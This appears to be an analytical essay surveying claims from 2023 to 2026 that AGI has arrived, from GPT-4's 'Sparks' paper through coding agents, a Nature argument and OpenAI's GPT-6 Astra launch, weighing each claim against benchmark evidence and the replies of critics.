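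Models were once much worse at operating software through its screen than at coding, but the gap is closing quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In Epoch AI's SpireClimb, models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the top models win only 17% to 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players.

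Those models' training data probably included a good deal about Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old. Its sequel came out in 2026, and Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, and the best human players win about 95% of games. Mantell and Stewart take this as a sign that earlier knowledge of the game does not fully explain the models' performance.

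AI models are also getting better at work with unclear goals, but their remaining faults are harder to name. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer mainly through simple errors or invented facts. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a more ambitious graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included too much information, while a human designer made a simple chart.

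The gap between coding and other work is largest for physical work, where progress is also fastest on recent figures. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's robot rankings, ahead of every system designed only for robots. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. In the year to August 2026, there was no measurable progress on tasks that require precision, but the leading model's odds on them have since improved 21-fold.

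Playground calculates that the top system would complete nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks within a year if the pace since September continued. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster forecast depends heavily on two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added most of the recent gain within eight days of each other. If their developers did train them specially for robots, further progress depends on how long that training keeps improving results, which is hard to predict from the models' coding scores.

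## The claims that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, people began to claim that AGI had arrived. The best language models were then much weaker than today's, which fail most freelance projects. People first cited particular feats, many in programming, and later the range of tasks one model could do. Programming became the main evidence again in early 2026, when coding agents began to work for long periods without help.

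### GPT-4 in 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. Much of their evidence came from coding tasks. GPT-4 wrote short Python functions from descriptions, built a small 3D game and traced the execution of programs by writing out the steps. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. Their version of GPT-4 handled only text, yet its program drew a recognisable unicorn.

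The unicorn is a better example than most of step 1 of the inference, from writing a program for a task to being able to do the task. TikZ has no command for unicorns, so the model had to decide where the legs, head and horn should go. But the same model often got sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong when it had to answer immediately, though it could easily have written a program to compute them. The evidence for step 2, from programs for many tasks to generality, was a set of examples that the researchers picked.

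Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a stronger claim in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the leading language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers are faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general because people could program it. They argued that the leading models were likewise already general, though later ones would be better. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, their main ground was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

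The distinction is sound, but the comparison with ENIAC proves less than it seems to. ENIAC was general because it could run many different programs, which people had to write. A language model receives a request in words and has to find the procedure itself, so it can accept requests about anything and still fail at many of them. The models of 2023, for example, would play chess on request but played very badly. They count as AGI only if the definition accepts a low level of performance.

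### Coding agents in early 2026

Around New Year 2026, several well-known programmers reported startling results with Claude Code. SmarterX quotes Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who wrote that it had generated in an hour what her team had built the year before. Dogan had given it a description of the problem. People can describe a problem much better after working on it for a year, so the hour does not include all the work behind the result.

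Dogan did not mention AGI in that post, but others soon did. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said in January that AI had already surpassed people by some definitions of AGI. According to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), her clearest example came from a single field, coding, where Claude performed at a level comparable to many of Anthropic's own engineers.

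Shambaugh's *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026* bases its claim on one bug fix. The bug had been open for 15 years in a software library that people download over a billion times a year. Shambaugh had spent a full day on it with little progress and expected to need at least another week. Claude Code fixed it in 50 minutes. The task was itself to write a program, so nobody can object that Claude Code wrote the program but cannot do the task. The fix was also new, since everyone who had tried before had failed. But it is a single success in programming, and step 2 requires success in many fields.

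*2026*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and names coding agents as the first systems to meet that definition. Its main example, however, is a recruiting task rather than a coding task. A founder asks an agent to find someone to lead the company's work with outside developers. The agent searches job profiles, switches to conference talks, checks who has an active following online and notices that one candidate has been posting less, which might mean that she is unhappy in her job. After 31 minutes, it drafts an email to her.

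The agent in the example changes its method when the first one fails, which is the kind of ability that matters for generality. But the story ends before anyone learns whether the woman wanted the job or would have been good at it. A programmer can see that something is wrong when software crashes, while a poor choice of candidate may take a year to show. Sequoia Capital admits that agents invent facts and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and it estimated that they could work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

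*AGI is here*, a post on the Alignment Forum from February, claims only "minimum viable AGI". Its four criteria are thinking, planning, achieving goals, and being "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". As evidence, it says that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could take over more coding than one would expect of a junior engineer. The models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, which the post attributes to their harnesses. It predicts that they could do so after a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, though they might use millions of tokens.

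The word "attempt" makes the fourth criterion easy to meet. The best agents of the time also attempted the projects in the Remote Labor Index and failed at more than nine in ten. The sandwich argument counts an ability that the models did not yet have but that somebody could give them by building something else. In February that was still a prediction, though a fair one. Language models now lead Playground's robot rankings, but the tokens they use to do so cost a great deal.

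Robin Sloan, a novelist, reached the same conclusion in January without relying on any feat. Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), says that researchers trained every earlier landmark system, such as AlphaGo, for one purpose, whereas training on human writing unexpectedly opened up "a vast field of action & response". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make the same argument, and it has the same gap, since a system can respond to a wide range of requests without succeeding at an equally wide range.

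### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case for AGI appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Its authors were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, Leon Bergen, a linguist, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, and Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, describe the argument. In outline, it runs:

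1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth across fields and real depth within them.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or surpass people. No individual person meets the first two demands either.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
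4. Language models converse like people and solve expert problems in many fields.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues do not require because few people make them.

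This argument treats coding as only one of many skills and barely relies on step 1, because most of its evidence is direct performance. It is weakest where it generalizes from a sample of tasks to "almost all". A month after the essay appeared, ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people could work out but the best models could hardly play. The official harness accounted for only part of this gap, which closed in September. Learning an unfamiliar game is a cognitive task that most people can do, and the essay's evidence from olympiads and examinations gave no sign of such a large gap.

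### Replies from philosophers

Chen and colleagues answered many objections in advance, and readers of Daily Nous disputed several of the answers.

| Objection to AGI | Answer in *Nature* | Reply at Daily Nous |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Daniel Story: the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it a bias to include human movement |
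| Models have no model of the world | They need only predict what would happen if things were different | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room, which the essay does not address |
| Models state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases | Elisa Freschi: models make mistakes of a completely different kind |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took one | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that children recognise patterns and models do not |

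The answer about the chess master works if AGI is defined by the abilities a system has, but not against Chollet, who would rate the slower learner lower. Freschi's last reply overstates the point, because needing more data to find a pattern is not the same as failing to find it.

The longest exchange was about agency. Chen and colleagues conceded that language models do not form their own goals, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user sets a task. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, who said he was no expert, objected that this comparison assumes, without argument, that intelligence does not need autonomy. He found it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

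Separating large goals from small ones makes the dispute easier to assess. An employee who works only on what a manager assigns still sets dozens of smaller goals each day, and nobody doubts that such a person has general intelligence. AI systems set smaller goals too. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 games come without a stated aim, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the aim in nearly all of them. If smaller goals count, the newest models meet much of Conner's condition. But if a system must also decide for itself which projects are worth starting, neither a coding test nor an ARC game can show that it does.

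The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the definition in the first premise with an old counterexample. A large enough look-up table could give a suitable reply to anything a judge might type, but it would not be intelligent. "Only the people who programmed it were," he wrote. Maudlin thinks good performance is evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do. He thinks the inference fails for present computers because we know how engineers built them.

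Maudlin's remark about the programmers credits the author of a program, not the program. When a coding agent works out an unfamiliar procedure and writes it down, the agent is the author. Maudlin could still say that the agent found the procedure in the wrong way, but he could not dismiss the agent by attributing the whole achievement to the program.

Another philosopher, Kenny Easwaran, doubted that very different minds can be ranked by generality. People are more general than thermostats, but some animals, corporations and AI systems may just have a different range of abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, similarly argues that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another.

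Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing success on tests with flexibility. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. People and models therefore reached the same answers in different ways, and a test that scores only the answers would not detect the difference.

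That objection applies to the evidence in the *Nature* essay. It applies to programming tests too, because a program can pass every test for reasons that fail on the next input. They also played down AI solutions to open problems in mathematics as fast recombination of existing techniques. That argument is weaker now because the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is much harder to dismiss in this way.

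### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. "For me personally, I do think we're there," the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he reportedly called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A formal declaration would once have had legal consequences under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but the clause no longer applied.

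Brockman's main reason was computer use. Since before OpenAI began in 2015, he had imagined an AI that worked through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he thought this ability could mark the start of the AGI era. Brockman explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. For two years, developers had written a separate connector, a small program that links a model to an application, for each piece of software they wanted a model to use, and many applications offered no way to do this. He described a model that can operate the screen as a person does as "almost this universal connector".

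This argument for generality rests on the model operating software that other people wrote, much as it might use a calculator, and not on its writing programs. Access to all software could make a model useful in many jobs, but it does not show that the model does those jobs well.

In the same interview, Brockman said it is only a detail whether a model's memories belong in its weights or in a scratchpad, as long as the system learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and distrust workarounds such as scratchpads. The disagreement affects how to judge Astra, which kept notes in files when it won at NetHack. By Brockman's standard, those notes are part of its memory.

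OpenAI's charter sets a much more demanding test, that AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's launch post compared Astra mainly with other models:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
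| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 34.7% |

A lead over other models does not show that Astra outperforms people. The post's tables do not include GDPval, OpenAI's own comparison of models with professionals. The clearest human comparison in the post comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, but playing them is not paid work. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, Astra fell well short of the standard for a colleague. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Astra has very broad ability, but not that it meets the charter's definition of AGI.

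The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives another OpenAI definition of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Astra is plainly smarter than humans at research mathematics, but the definition doesn't specify in how many other fields a system must be smarter to count as "generally" so.

### Jensen Huang's claims

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. According to the Free Press Journal, his post based the claim on OpenAI's rapid progress over four years and on training on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, with 400,000 more processors to come. Huang had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

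Neither reason supports either step of the inference. The number of chips indicates what a model cost to train, not what it can do, and a field can progress rapidly towards a goal while still being some way from it. Huang also has an obvious commercial interest in people believing that more chips have produced AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

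Huang had made a similar claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March. Fridman's unusual test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang said this was already possible, but added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (TechSpot). An agent might pass such a test by writing one app that becomes popular for a few months. That would be an example of step 1, where a program does well and its author takes the credit, and it would be little evidence that the agent could manage staff or keep customers.

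Huang's evidence in March was the success of OpenClaw, the agent harness that did badly on the public ARC-AGI-3 games two months later. TechSpot reports that between the two announcements he also told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks. Others call a system narrow if it is general only for certain tasks.

### Feats of different systems

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid for, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test,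 in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities these tests require.

The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof. Astra then formalised it so that a computer could check every step, and verified it.

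The solution is strong evidence about what OpenAI can build, but only the formalisation is evidence about Astra. AGI means one system with a wide range of abilities. If a company's first model proves theorems, its second operates spreadsheets and its third designs proteins, the company's achievements will look general even if each model is a specialist. One could count such models together, as Drexler does, but then the claim of AGI is no longer about Astra.

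The Society's own table needs the same care, because it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, marked as such, for two tests: the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain. Newer models are usually better, so it is reasonable to guess that the earlier results still hold. But developers also change how models talk, and a model that proves more theorems than its predecessor may not be better at passing for a person.

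### What sceptics said about Astra

Gary Marcus's first response was friendlier than his later one. In the physics forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that Astra seemed to be "a genuine advance". Marcus felt vindicated because Astra built symbolic models of the games it played. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and predicted that Astra would do best where answers can be checked and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Epoch AI's results a month later fit this prediction. Forrester reports that after Huang's post, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". He was right about the post, but Brockman and OpenAI had offered evidence.

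Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is an odd argument against AGI, because a system that could do everything one capable person can do, and faster, would satisfy most definitions. The lack of a creative spark is hard to test, but Astra's work on prime numbers counts against it to some degree. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186.

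Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. He expects such a system to be more compact than people, to have read less than they have, and to learn and reason much better. Astra's skill on unfamiliar games does not answer his objection, because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures only what a model does inside a game, not how much it read beforehand. But Bach's standard is well above human level, so a system could fail to meet it and still be an AGI in the usual sense.

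Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports the views of two Australian specialists. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, and such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but not a claim that it matches most of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's economic definition because it neglects care and ethical judgement, and because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked what "smarter than humans" means: which humans, at what, and with which tools.

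Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, arguing that the term has no stable definition or measurement. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's announcement, but it is an equally good reason not to claim that Astra isn't AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently gone further and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Forrester, a consultancy, considers moving the goalposts the biggest mistake that independent critics keep making. Musser gives this complaint some historical support, describing how the field redefined the difference between people and machines after each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, to keep the two distinct.

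There was often a good reason to stop treating success on a test as proof of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter had been wrong to treat chess as a test of it. IQ tests failed in a similar way. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests by recognising a few common types of question, though it could do nothing else.

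Some objections also predate the successes they are used to dismiss. Critics of the Turing test now say that a machine can pass without understanding anything, but Searle said so in 1980, when no program came close to passing. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, six months before Astra almost achieved a perfect score, it said that such a score would not prove AGI. Nilsson proposed in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay, so a critic who holds Astra to that standard is using one that has not changed in two decades.

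The complaint is fairer when critics ask for more than people can do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Bach's compact system that learns much better than people fits that description, as do several of the Marcus–Brundage tasks. Marcus, however, has kept to the same list since 2024.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing necessary conditions for AGI with sufficient ones. When Marcus said in 2025 that an AGI should be able to solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, he was stating a necessary condition, so a system that fails is ruled out but one that passes is not thereby shown to be AGI. Critics who announce such requirements one at a time, each after a model has met the last, do appear to be changing the standard, even when each requirement is reasonable.

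Some of those announcing AGI have lowered the standard for it. OpenAI's charter requires a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Brockman asked only whether it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. *AGI is here* requires only that a system attempt most tasks, and Huang accepted a system that could build a company, even if the company did not last. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the *Nature* essay of lowering the standard, but that accusation is weaker because the essay's definition, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", is close to the usual one. The essay's evidence, however, covered too few of those tasks.
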